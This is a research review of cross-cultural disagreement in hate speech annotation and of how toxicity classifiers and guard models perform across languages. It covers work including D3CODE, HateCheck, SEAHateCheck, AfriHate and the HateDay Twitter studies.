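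### D3CODE: 21 countries and a questionnaire about morals

Five countries are too few to reveal a global pattern. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight cultural regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 comments were on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Earlier annotators had found half the comments ambiguous, another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the team chose the remaining 10% for their moral content. Participants also answered 36 questions about their moral values, such as how much they care about protecting others from harm ("care") or avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination ("purity").

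*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same ratings, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale where 0 means not offensive at all, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Age, gender and social status did not explain the differences. China's average was below 0.6, though an unusually large share of its participants were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when participants from China were excluded.

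Regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. For example, one comment asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most people in the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America and North America found it offensive, while most people in the other four regions did not. This split does not match the usual division between Western and non-Western countries.

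Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, correlated best with majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst with those from Oceania and the East Asian group. This also complicates the idea that moderation tools apply an American standard. Davani and colleagues suggest that these correlations may reflect the large share of crowdworkers who live in the Global South. They may also reflect Perspective's generally high scores, since raters in Oceania and East Asia were the least likely to take offence. The comparison doesn't contradict the Swahili specialist's complaint of an "American scale", because the complaint was about Kenyan usage and every comment in D3CODE is in English.

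This is the dataset's main limit, because English comments contain few of the slurs, celebrations and political disputes of, say, Egypt or Vietnam, and local knowledge should matter most for judging those. D3CODE therefore probably underestimates how much people in different countries would disagree about posts from those countries. The team also recruited only people who said they read and wrote English well, and their outlooks may be more alike than those of their compatriots. Comprehension is also hard to compare. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2–4% elsewhere. It seems unlikely that Americans understood English comments less well than Egyptians did. Perhaps people in some regions were more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed, in which case some of the regional differences come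 from those guesses.

### Severity and the cost of mistakes

A yes-or-no label also leaves out how bad a post is, which companies need to know to decide what to review first. Davani and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Jiang and colleagues, which found that people in eight countries differed in how severe they considered harmful content. If a company orders its review queue by one country's ranking, posts that people in another country consider urgent may wait.

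*Hate Knows No Boundaries*, a survey of 18- to 25-year-olds in six countries, found that most had seen online hate in the previous three months. They came across it on similar platforms and in similar ways, but the usual targets and the respondents' emotional reactions varied by country.

People may also disagree about what a platform should do with a hateful post, and about which mistakes are worse. *How do you feel?* (2023) asked participants to judge scenarios in which software handled hate speech correctly, wrongly flagged a harmless post, missed a hateful one or made no decision. Nationality and language produced the most significant differences among the characteristics compared, which included sex and ethnicity. In the first version of the scenarios, the software removed hateful posts. After a pilot with 24 people produced inconsistent answers, the researchers had it show the posts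 lower in the feed instead, partly because removal could be controversial. The answers therefore concern a mild penalty, and views on deletion might differ more. If these differences hold up in larger samples, a threshold that balances wrongful flagging and missed harm acceptably in one country may not do so in another, even if both countries agree on every label.

### Individuals differ more than countries do

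People from the same country also disagree, which is the best objection to explaining all this by culture. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same comments from crowdworkers in 50 countries. Differences between countries were highly significant, but those between individuals were larger. Similarly, Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance in D3CODE's ratings to individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Moral values explained part of the variation between individuals. People who scored one point above their country's average on the value of care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the country's average had no significant effect.

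But a company trains a classifier on many people's labels, and individual differences partly cancel out when it combines them. If $n$ people from one country rate a post, the variance in their average that comes from who they are is roughly

$$\sigma^2_{\text{country}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{individual}}}{n}.$$

With D3CODE's figures, the term for country and region combined is 3.6% of the total variance whatever the size of the panel, while the term for individuals falls from 13.2% for three people to 3.6% for eleven. For a panel of three, it therefore matters more which individuals take part than which country they live in. In a training set with hundreds of annotators from one country, individual differences mostly average out, but the country's general strictness remains. The 3.6% for country and region covers only general strictness, so it would not include a difference between Australians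 and Americans if they took offence equally often but at different words.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) raise another challenge in *Who and What?*, where they found no annotator characteristic that consistently predicted ratings across four English datasets. They used a statistical method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, no characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In D3CODE, the moral value of care did, and in the fourth dataset, the annotator's opinion of the particular post did, such as whether a platform should remove it.

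This is good evidence against assuming that, for example, women or older people always label more strictly. It is weaker evidence about nationality, because only D3CODE recorded the annotators' countries. Maurer and colleagues also found many effects that depended on both the annotator and the text. For instance, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts with slurs related to prostitution. But when they split D3CODE's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. An interaction between being Egyptian and a post's abusive words appeared in only one half, so a single sample of Egyptians may not represent Egypt.

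A person's beliefs can also lead them to make both moderation errors. *Annotators with Attitudes* compared ratings of anti-Black posts with ratings of posts in African American English. Annotators who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their ratings would miss more abuse of Black people and wrongly flag more of their ordinary speech. These are correlations, but they show that recruiting annotators from the right country is not enough if they are prejudiced against the people whose posts they label.

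In *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agreed more about the most and least hateful comments than about those in the middle. A single label may therefore work well enough in many countries for clearly hateful posts, such as explicit threats, and for clearly harmless ones, such as recipes.

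### What a majority vote hides

Many datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, often among three or five annotators. The table shows how often such a vote marks a post as harmful if the annotators are drawn at random from a large pool and judge independently.

| Share of the pool that considers the post harmful | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
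| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |

If only 20% of the pool recognises a local slur, a majority of three annotators will mark the post as harmful about one time in ten, and a majority of five even less often. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the wrong label more consistent. When opinion is divided 60 to 40, the label is not much better than a coin toss, although it appears in the dataset as a fact.

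Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched the majority on about 80% of undisputed test posts, but only 58% of disputed ones. Its confidence still averaged 71% when it misclassified posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", so a platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers might miss these errors. Carelessness probably explains only some of the disagreement, since annotators who chose different labels had often highlighted the same words as their reason. HateXplain doesn't record who the annotators were, so nobody can tell whether culture played a part.

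For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. The annotators had to be citizens of the relevant country, born there and still living there. Annotators from the same country still disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator marked 33% of comments as sexist and another marked 55%. All nine annotators labelled at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments correctly, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Because the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect, their individual differences did not cancel out as they would in a large pool.

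Bazaid and Zubiaga tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models trained on the new labels. Error rates were 30–45% on disputed comments and 9–23% on unanimous ones. Much of this gap comes from the labels, since each two-to-one vote also makes one of the three human annotators "wrong". In 19 of the misclassified comments, the writer disparaged women in general, yet most of the annotators had voted "not sexist". One annotator had dissented on 14 of these, so a model that agreed with the dissenter was marked wrong. Scoring methods that allow for disagreement can avoid this.

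GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models had similar overall scores but made different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly flagged too much, while the smaller models more often missed sexism that contained no insult, such as a comment that a wife's duty is obedience. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged. The largest group, 35 comments, gave advice about religion or modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of these "not sexist". One was an Egyptian comment that told a "sister" that the hijab is a religious obligation. The prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism, so the model applied the same definition differently from people who live where the comment was posted.

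The study cannot show whether Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans disagree with each other, because each group judged only comments in its own dialect. The strict recruitment rules also make agreement more likely. Bazaid and Zubiaga introduced them after a pilot in which some residents, including one of another nationality, gave markedly different answers. The rules are sensible if the aim is to capture one community's view, but they leave out immigrants and returning emigrants, who also use platforms.

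### Whether annotators should follow a rule or give their own view

How a company should treat these disagreements depends on what it asked the annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, and the dataset serves as a survey of beliefs. In prescriptive labelling, they apply the view in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

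If people are asked of the Australian post, "Do you find this hateful?", an American's "no" and an Australian's "yes" can both be accurate answers, and a majority vote discards one of them. If they are asked to apply the rule "Slurs against Indigenous peoples are hate speech", the American's "no" is a mistake, which the company can prevent by listing the slur in the guidelines. The company can then treat further disagreement as a sign that the guidelines are unclear or that someone misapplied them.

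*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive labelling for moderation systems. This makes sense because users can reasonably expect a platform to apply the same rule to everyone, and they can only contest a decision if they know which rule it was based on. Descriptive labels suit other purposes, such as finding where communities disagree or training models to predict individual annotators' answers.

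Rules have reduced disagreement less than one might hope. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) gave one of two groups of internet users a definition of hate speech. That group's opinions moved partly towards the definition, but their judgements did not become more reliable. In D3CODE, half the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 15.2 for those participants and 19.0 for the others, so the definition narrowed the regional differences without removing them. That definition relied on words such as "rude", "vulgar" and "hurtful", which people need their own norms to apply. More detail may help, but annotators still disagreed on a third of the comments under Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines, which described eight types of sexism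 with examples in each dialect.

Even if annotators apply a rule with perfect consistency, someone still has to decide whose view the rule should express. If a company's guidelines classed all religious advice about women's dress as sexist, well-trained annotators would label the Egyptian comment about the hijab as harmful, and the dataset would show no disagreement. A descriptive survey of Egyptians could reveal the conflict before the company trained a model, but it couldn't settle what the rule should be, because a local majority may itself be prejudiced against a local minority. Davani and colleagues similarly say of their own data that if one group finds less content offensive than another, it doesn't follow that moderation policy should differ for that group.

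## Tests of text classifiers and language models on purpose-built cases

Disagreement between annotators makes a classifier's errors hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by writing short cases with clear answers. A set of such cases that all check one ability is called a functional test, and the method is borrowed from software engineering.

### HateCheck and its multilingual successor

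Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 29 functional tests for English. They chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, while "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless. "Queer" is an attack in the first statement and a name that people use for themselves in the second, so a system that decides by that word alone will misclassify one of them.

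Most cases come from templates, so the same sentence appears with seven different groups as its subject. Five annotators checked each case, and the final set of 3,728 contains only those for which at least four agreed with the intended label.

Röttger and colleagues tested four systems, which are now obsolete. Google's Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases but let through only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It let through 28% of the friendly uses of slurs, 16–18% of the counter-speech (cases that object to someone else's hate speech) and 4% of negated statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial service, missed 91% of the hateful cases but flagged most friendly uses of slurs. All four systems let through at least 98% of harmless swearing, such as a complaint about forgotten keys, perhaps because ordinary swearing is common in training data, unlike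 friendly uses of slurs.

The other two systems were classifiers trained on different datasets. One, trained on the 2017 dataset that Davidson co-created, correctly classified 35% of the template cases about women and 69–74% of the same sentences about other groups. The other correctly classified 52% of the cases about women but only 37% of those about disabled people. Since the two classifiers had the same architecture, the training data probably caused the difference between them.

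Röttger and colleagues stress that functional tests can reveal a model's weaknesses but cannot prove that it works well in general. They left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and they also left out anything that depends on the surrounding conversation. Local social context matters most in these cases, so a system could pass every test and still fail in a new setting.

For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native speakers adapted the English cases to ten more languages. They could change the idioms and the targets, and the Hindi cases include abuse of lower-caste people. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, and the Hindi cases are in Latin letters instead of the standard Devanagari script. The team dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs, which had no direct equivalents in most of the languages.

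Researchers trained a classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its macro F1 score (the average of its F1 scores on hateful and harmless cases) was 84.7 on unseen posts from its Spanish dataset but only 69.5 on purpose-built Spanish test cases, so the ordinary evaluation missed much of its weakness. Its lowest scores on the purpose-built cases were 58.1 for Hindi and 59.4 for Arabic, mainly because it flagged harmless cases as hateful. In Arabic, it caught 93% of dehumanising statements but correctly allowed only 48% of positive statements about a group and 10% of counter-speech that quotes hate. Lack of training data in a language does not fully explain these results, because the classifier scored highest on Mandarin (71.5), which was not in its hate speech training data either.

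### Five open systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used the English and multilingual cases to test five freely available systems:

- a list of offensive words, developed mostly by translation from Italian
- a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages
- Qwen3Guard 0.6B, a small guard model with 0.6 billion parameters
- Qwen3Guard 8B, a larger guard model from the same family
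- PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, whose training languages include all eleven in the test.

The tests measured how often each system flagged harmless cases that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, negated hate and friendly mentions of a group. They also measured how often each system missed implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. One English example is the claim that a group belongs in a zoo.

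Both error rates depend on the threshold, so Sabadin and colleagues also calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{hateful}}>s_{\text{harmless}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{hateful}}=s_{\text{harmless}}).$$

A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5. When the AUC is close to 0.5, changing the threshold helps little, because any threshold flags harmless posts at almost the same rate as hateful ones.

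Human annotators give a yes or no instead of a score. Suppose an annotator flags a share $r$ of the hateful cases and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. In a random pair, the annotator flags only the hateful case with probability $r(1-f)$, and gives both cases the same answer with probability $rf+(1-r)(1-f)$. The AUC is therefore

$$r(1-f)+\tfrac12\left[rf+(1-r)(1-f)\right]=\frac{r+(1-f)}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. It can be used to compare the systems with the native speakers who labelled the cases when the test suites were created.

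| AUC | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native-speaker annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system performed reliably worse than the annotators. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French, where the annotators had marked 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the French cases are contested. Careless annotation could also explain the French labels, since Röttger and colleagues found that most disagreements in the multilingual suite arose because annotators had not followed the guidelines. If so, the systems would have fallen further short of more careful annotators.

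The small guard model had an average AUC of 0.65 across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, and both larger models averaged 0.81. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger models did little or no better than the small one. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 0.33 for PolyGuard. A company that chose a model by its average score would get one with a larger gap between languages.

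The error rates show what this could mean for users.

| | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Romanised Hindi | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard's threshold is clearly too low for the English cases, where its AUC of 0.87 means that a higher threshold would balance the two errors better. In Arabic and Hindi, its scores barely separate hateful cases from harmless ones, so a higher threshold would mostly replace wrongful flags with missed hate. Both models flagged the fewest harmless cases in romanised Hindi, which would look like fair treatment to anyone who did not also count the hate they missed.

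PolyGuard's reliance on machine-translated training data may explain its results in these two languages. Translation software normally produces Standard Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari script, so the model may have been trained on little Egyptian Arabic or romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a list of supported languages would not reveal this emergent bias, because it includes the language but not the variety that people use. Software can classify romanised Hindi to some extent. The older toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.64 on it, the highest of the five systems, and missed only 19% of the implicit hate, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless cases.

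These results have several limits. Sabadin and colleagues used guard models to moderate hate speech, but developers build these models to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy. That could explain some of the heavy flagging, but it does not readily explain why results were so much worse for Arabic and Hindi than for other languages. The study included no frontier models, and its largest system had only 8 billion parameters. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so the exact percentages are uncertain. HateCheck has been public for years, so it may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated their scores. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the differences across the world's languages are probably larger.

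The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. They did not test any of its products, and they published their code and data.

### Larger language models and languages with less data

Research has found that language models' own safety behaviour is also weaker in low-resource languages. Moderation tests of larger models are less discouraging but still show gaps.

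*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended functional tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to choose the groups to cover. The Philippine and Vietnamese cases include abuse of people living with HIV, and the Thai cases include abuse of vulnerable workers. Language models and native speakers translated 655 English templates, and annotators then validated 13,579 finished cases.

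Without extra training, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had the highest F1 score in all four languages, ranging from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Smaller open models varied more. Pangea, an open multilingual model, scored 74 in Vietnamese but only 54 in Tagalog, which was missing from its multilingual pretraining. The hardest language was Thai for o3 and Google's Gemini, but Tagalog for seven of the nine smaller open models, so it is hard to attribute low scores to features of the language itself, such as its tones or grammar.

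Most models recognised open threats and slurs but struggled with counter-speech and negated hate, the same weaknesses HateCheck found in 2020. Ng and colleagues then trained the open models on up to 5,000 labelled social media posts per language. The score of Google's Gemma rose from 77 to 82 in Thai, above that of o3, which did not receive this training, but fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin. Counter-speech results improved in several languages but often stayed below 50%. Some models became worse at recognising implicit hate in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts contained plenty of open abuse but too few examples of subtler distinctions.

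The suite is less local than its list of target groups suggests, because its sentence patterns come from English and its cases deliberately contain little code-switching. To get more natural wording, Ng and colleagues also had a language model write cases with local slang. On these cases, o3's score fell from 83 to 75 in Tagalog and from 89 to 82 in Indonesian. Faulty cases may explain some of this drop, since only 72% of a checked sample met the quality standard.

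*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real tweets selected for likely abuse. It compares general language models with AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model pretrained on African languages. After training on labelled posts from all 15 languages, the small model had an average macro F1 score of 78. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest general models, scored about 62 without examples and about 71 with 20. Even with the examples, it trailed the small model by 24 points in Hausa and 21 in Xhosa.

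This comparison favours the small model, which was trained and scored on labels from the same annotators, so its advantage may partly reflect familiarity with their conventions. GPT-4o is also obsolete, and newer models may have closed the gap. Even against GPT-4o, the locally trained model did not always score higher. In Yorùbá, GPT-4o with 20 examples scored 77 overall and the small model 74. The difference was greatest for hate speech, where a single run of each gave F1 scores of 53 for GPT-4o and 12 for the small model. The dataset contains only 150 hateful Yorùbá posts, too few for the small model to learn the category well.

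Another way to detect a language gap is to give a model the same post in its original language and in English translation. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 this way on about 4,500 Urdu posts. Each model labelled the original post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it, and labelled the translation.

| | Different label in English | Flagged in English but passed in Urdu |
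|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The three larger models were more consistent, but still labeled about one post in six differently depending on the language. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the right-hand column the "missed-in-Urdu" rate, which assumes the English label is correct. A translation can make a harmless post sound harsher, so some of these posts may be harmless. The percentages are shares of all posts, including harmless ones, so they don't show what share of harmful posts a model misses. When the team repeated the test on 125 posts using Google Translate, the number of changed labels was similar, but a weaker translation system produced many more changes.

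Urdu in Latin letters produced the fewest changed labels, which seems to conflict with the results for romanised Hindi, a closely related form of writing. But unchanged labels can still be wrong, since a model that labelled every post normal in both languages would change none and miss all the hate. The Latin-script posts also came from different datasets, one of which had labels for emotions instead of hate. Kara-Isitt and colleagues therefore treat this result as tentative.

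Newer models still flag text wrongly, as Bazaid and Zubiaga found with GPT-5.6 Terra in Arabic. But purpose-built cases cannot show how many errors a platform's users would encounter, because difficult examples are much rarer in ordinary traffic. To estimate that, researchers need representative samples of real posts, like those *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used to test GPT-5.1.

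### Whether reliance on wording causes both errors

Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag friendly speech that shares words with abuse and miss abuse that uses polite words because they judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. If this is right, making a system more or less sensitive only exchanges one error for the other.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran a toxicity scorer on the tweets of prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use "mock impoliteness", playful insults that help LGBTQ people cope with hostility, whereas someone can argue for racial exclusion without using rude words. The study scored whole accounts and did not count posts that a platform had wrongly removed or left up.

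The offensive-word list in the eleven-language test is the clearest case because it uses only wording. In English, it flagged 53% of the harmless cases and missed 61% of the implicit hate, which is worse than guessing. It caught implicit hate mostly through group names such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused many of its wrongful flags. In Arabic, where it matched few words, it flagged only 4% of the harmless cases and missed all of the implicit hate. Across the languages, those with more wrongful flags tended to have less missed hate (rank correlation of −0.91, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

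The evidence is weaker for systems that learn from examples. A low AUC shows that a system cannot separate the two kinds of case, but not why. Someone who knew no Arabic would also have an AUC of about 0.5, without relying on wording. The guard models' results in romanised Hindi look more like a failure to understand the language, because the models flagged less and missed more than in other languages. A model that understood the words but judged only by them should have flagged many harmless cases too. The labels that changed between Urdu and English also point to comprehension or translation problems, since the intended meaning stayed the same.

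Uneven scoring across languages is another cause. The toxicity classifier typically gave harmless cases a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With one threshold for both languages, Portuguese speakers would get more wrongful flags and French speakers less protection, even if the classifier distinguished hate from harmless speech equally well in both. A company could reduce this difference by setting a separate threshold for each language, but that would not improve the classifier's weak ability to distinguish the two kinds of speech.

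The two kinds of error can also share a cause without affecting the same people. For both the word list and the toxicity classifier, the languages with the most wrongful flags tended to have the fewest misses. Sabadin and colleagues present PolyGuard in Arabic as a case where both errors affect one language. Its rate of wrongful flagging there, 69%, was the highest of the eleven languages, and it missed more implicit hate than in any other language except Hindi. But the researchers calculated that the differences in PolyGuard's wrongful flagging between languages were no larger than chance would produce. The evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it wrongly flags them more often.

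The single-cause argument works best when a system understands the language but cannot tell an attack from a quotation, a denial or a joke. Paired cases such as those in HateCheck are useful for training a system to make these distinctions. A model that cannot understand romanised Hindi first needs more ordinary romanised Hindi text.

Sabadin and colleagues propose that systems recognise harmful behaviour, such as demanding money or isolating someone from friends, because behaviour varies less between languages than vocabulary does. They have not tested whether this works better. Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old and harmless when an older sister sends it while planning a surprise present. To distinguish the two, a system needs to know who is writing to whom, which requires access to more of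 users' private conversations.

Even a system designed to recognise insults by what they do would need local knowledge. Muhammad and colleagues found that the Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The system would have to identify which meaning applied before it could distinguish a greeting from an attack.

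## Measurements on representative samples of real posts

A random sample of all posts on a platform reflects the true share of hateful posts, while purpose-built tests and keyword searches greatly overstate it. The sample also includes harmless remarks that nobody would think to write as test cases, and it can show which groups people attack and whether the company responds.

Few representative samples of real posts exist, because annotators have to read hundreds of harmless posts for every hateful one and platforms seldom give researchers access to all posts. Twitter (now X) once did, and researchers collected all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, from a 24-hour period around 21 September 2022. They collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared.

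Two linked studies use this collection. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 240,000 randomly chosen tweets, 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day and checked which were still online five months later.

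The samples are representative only of the settings they cover. The eight languages account for 54% of original tweets, and Japanese, which accounts for another 21%, is not among them. The researchers chose only languages that already had an academic hate speech dataset, so the worst-served languages are absent and the gaps between languages are probably wider than these studies can show. They could determine a user's country from the profile for only about a quarter of users.

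### From 87% on tests to 9% on real posts

Both studies score classifiers by average precision, which needs no threshold. The classifier ranks all posts from most to least likely to be hateful. At each hateful post in the ranking, one calculates the share of posts down to that point that are hateful, and then averages these shares. If there are $H$ hateful posts and the $i$-th of them stands at position $k_i$, then

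$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{i}{k_i}.$$

Suppose a sample contains two hateful posts and the classifier ranks them second and tenth. The average precision is $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{2}{10}\right)=35\%$. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of hateful posts in the sample.

In *HateDay*, publicly available models had a mean average precision of 87.2% on functional tests, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on real tweets. Much of this fall occurs because hateful posts are much rarer among real tweets. Even a random ranking would score more than 50% on HateCheck, where most cases are hateful, but less than 1% on real tweets. The fall therefore overstates how much worse the models become at distinguishing hateful posts from others. But a platform has to work with the real share of hateful posts, so the 9.4% figure is the most relevant to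 it.

The audit found that, across languages, 38% of the tweets that classifiers scored in the top 0.5% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. These errors often outnumbered the hateful tweets. Other errors came from tweets that quoted or discussed hate. To show how common such tweets are, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing a group, such as "death to Jews" in several languages. Only five of the 90 matches were actual hate, so a filter that deleted every match would have been wrong 94% of the time.

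### Languages and countries

The 9.4% average includes weak models. The best models in *HateDay* averaged 23.1% for the European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The audit repeated the measurement with larger samples and new labels and found a similar gap.

| | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Average precision of the best ranking model | Hateful tweets removed after five months |
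|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% | 20% |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% | 18% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | 9% |
| German | 74 | 12% | 16% |
| English | 58 | 11% | 26% |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | 22% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | 24% |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% | 23% |

Perspective produced the best ranking in every language. Its Turkish score is especially poor given that hateful tweets were more common in Turkish than in most of the other languages, and a random ranking would have scored about 0.5%. The English score is harder to explain, because English has more training data than any other language, yet its score is much closer to Arabic's than to Spanish's. Part of the reason may be that English-language tweets come from many countries with different slang and conflicts.

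Tonneau and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, giving it a definition of hate speech and one tweet at a time. It caught most of the hateful tweets but flagged so many harmless ones that its precision was very low, and it too did worst in the non-European languages. Some of its apparent false alarms may be due to a difference in definitions. GPT-5.1 was told to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the annotators' definition required incitement to violence or a direct attack. The researchers did not test GPT-5.1 with local examples or information about the conversation, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

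The results for countries do not fit a simple contrast between the West and the rest.

| | Average precision in *HateDay* | Average precision in the audit | Hateful tweets among 30,000 in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 42.9% | 28% | 167 |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | 5% | 51 |
| United States | 12.3% | 7% | 52 |
| Kenya | 9.1% | 10% | 59 |

In both studies, models performed better on posts from India than on posts from the United States, where most of their data came from, so the amount of data from a country does not by itself explain performance. Part of India's lead is again due to how common hateful posts are there. In *HateDay*, hateful tweets were about eight times as common in India as in Kenya, which raises precision even if the error rates are the same.

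Nigeria's fall from second place to last is a reason not to read much into the country ranking. With only 51 hateful tweets, average precision depends heavily on how highly a model scores a few of them, and the labels changed between the studies. For Nigeria, the audit's models included one that the World Bank had released for Nigerian tweets, but it ranked them less well than Perspective did. No model for Kenya was available.

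### Who the targets are

*HateDay* attributes some of the poor performance to differences between the groups targeted in academic datasets and those targeted in real posts. In India, for example, people attack each other over caste, which datasets built around American or European conflicts rarely cover. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of racist posts and 30% of casteist ones. Its recall is 87% on a test set where 95% of the hate is racist and 5% casteist, but only 60% on real posts if the hate is split evenly between the two.

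Broad categories can hide this mismatch. In the audit, the most common grounds for hate were race, ethnicity and national origin, followed by gender. These are standard categories, but the violent tweets that stayed online included attacks on Tutsis, Greeks, Palestinians and Russians. One called Rwanda's president a cockroach, a word that those who incited the 1994 genocide used for Tutsis. A dataset could contain many examples of ethnic hate but none that target these groups.

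### Why the two studies count different amounts of hate

*HateDay* puts the share of hateful tweets at about 0.7%, while the audit puts it at 0.29% across the eight languages. Both studies sampled tweets from the same day, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. Labelling is the most likely cause. The audit's annotators applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, so they counted abuse as hateful only if it incited violence or directly attacked a protected group. The first author then checked every tweet that any of the three annotators had marked as hateful and corrected any wrong labels. A narrower rule and stricter checking both tend to remove borderline cases.

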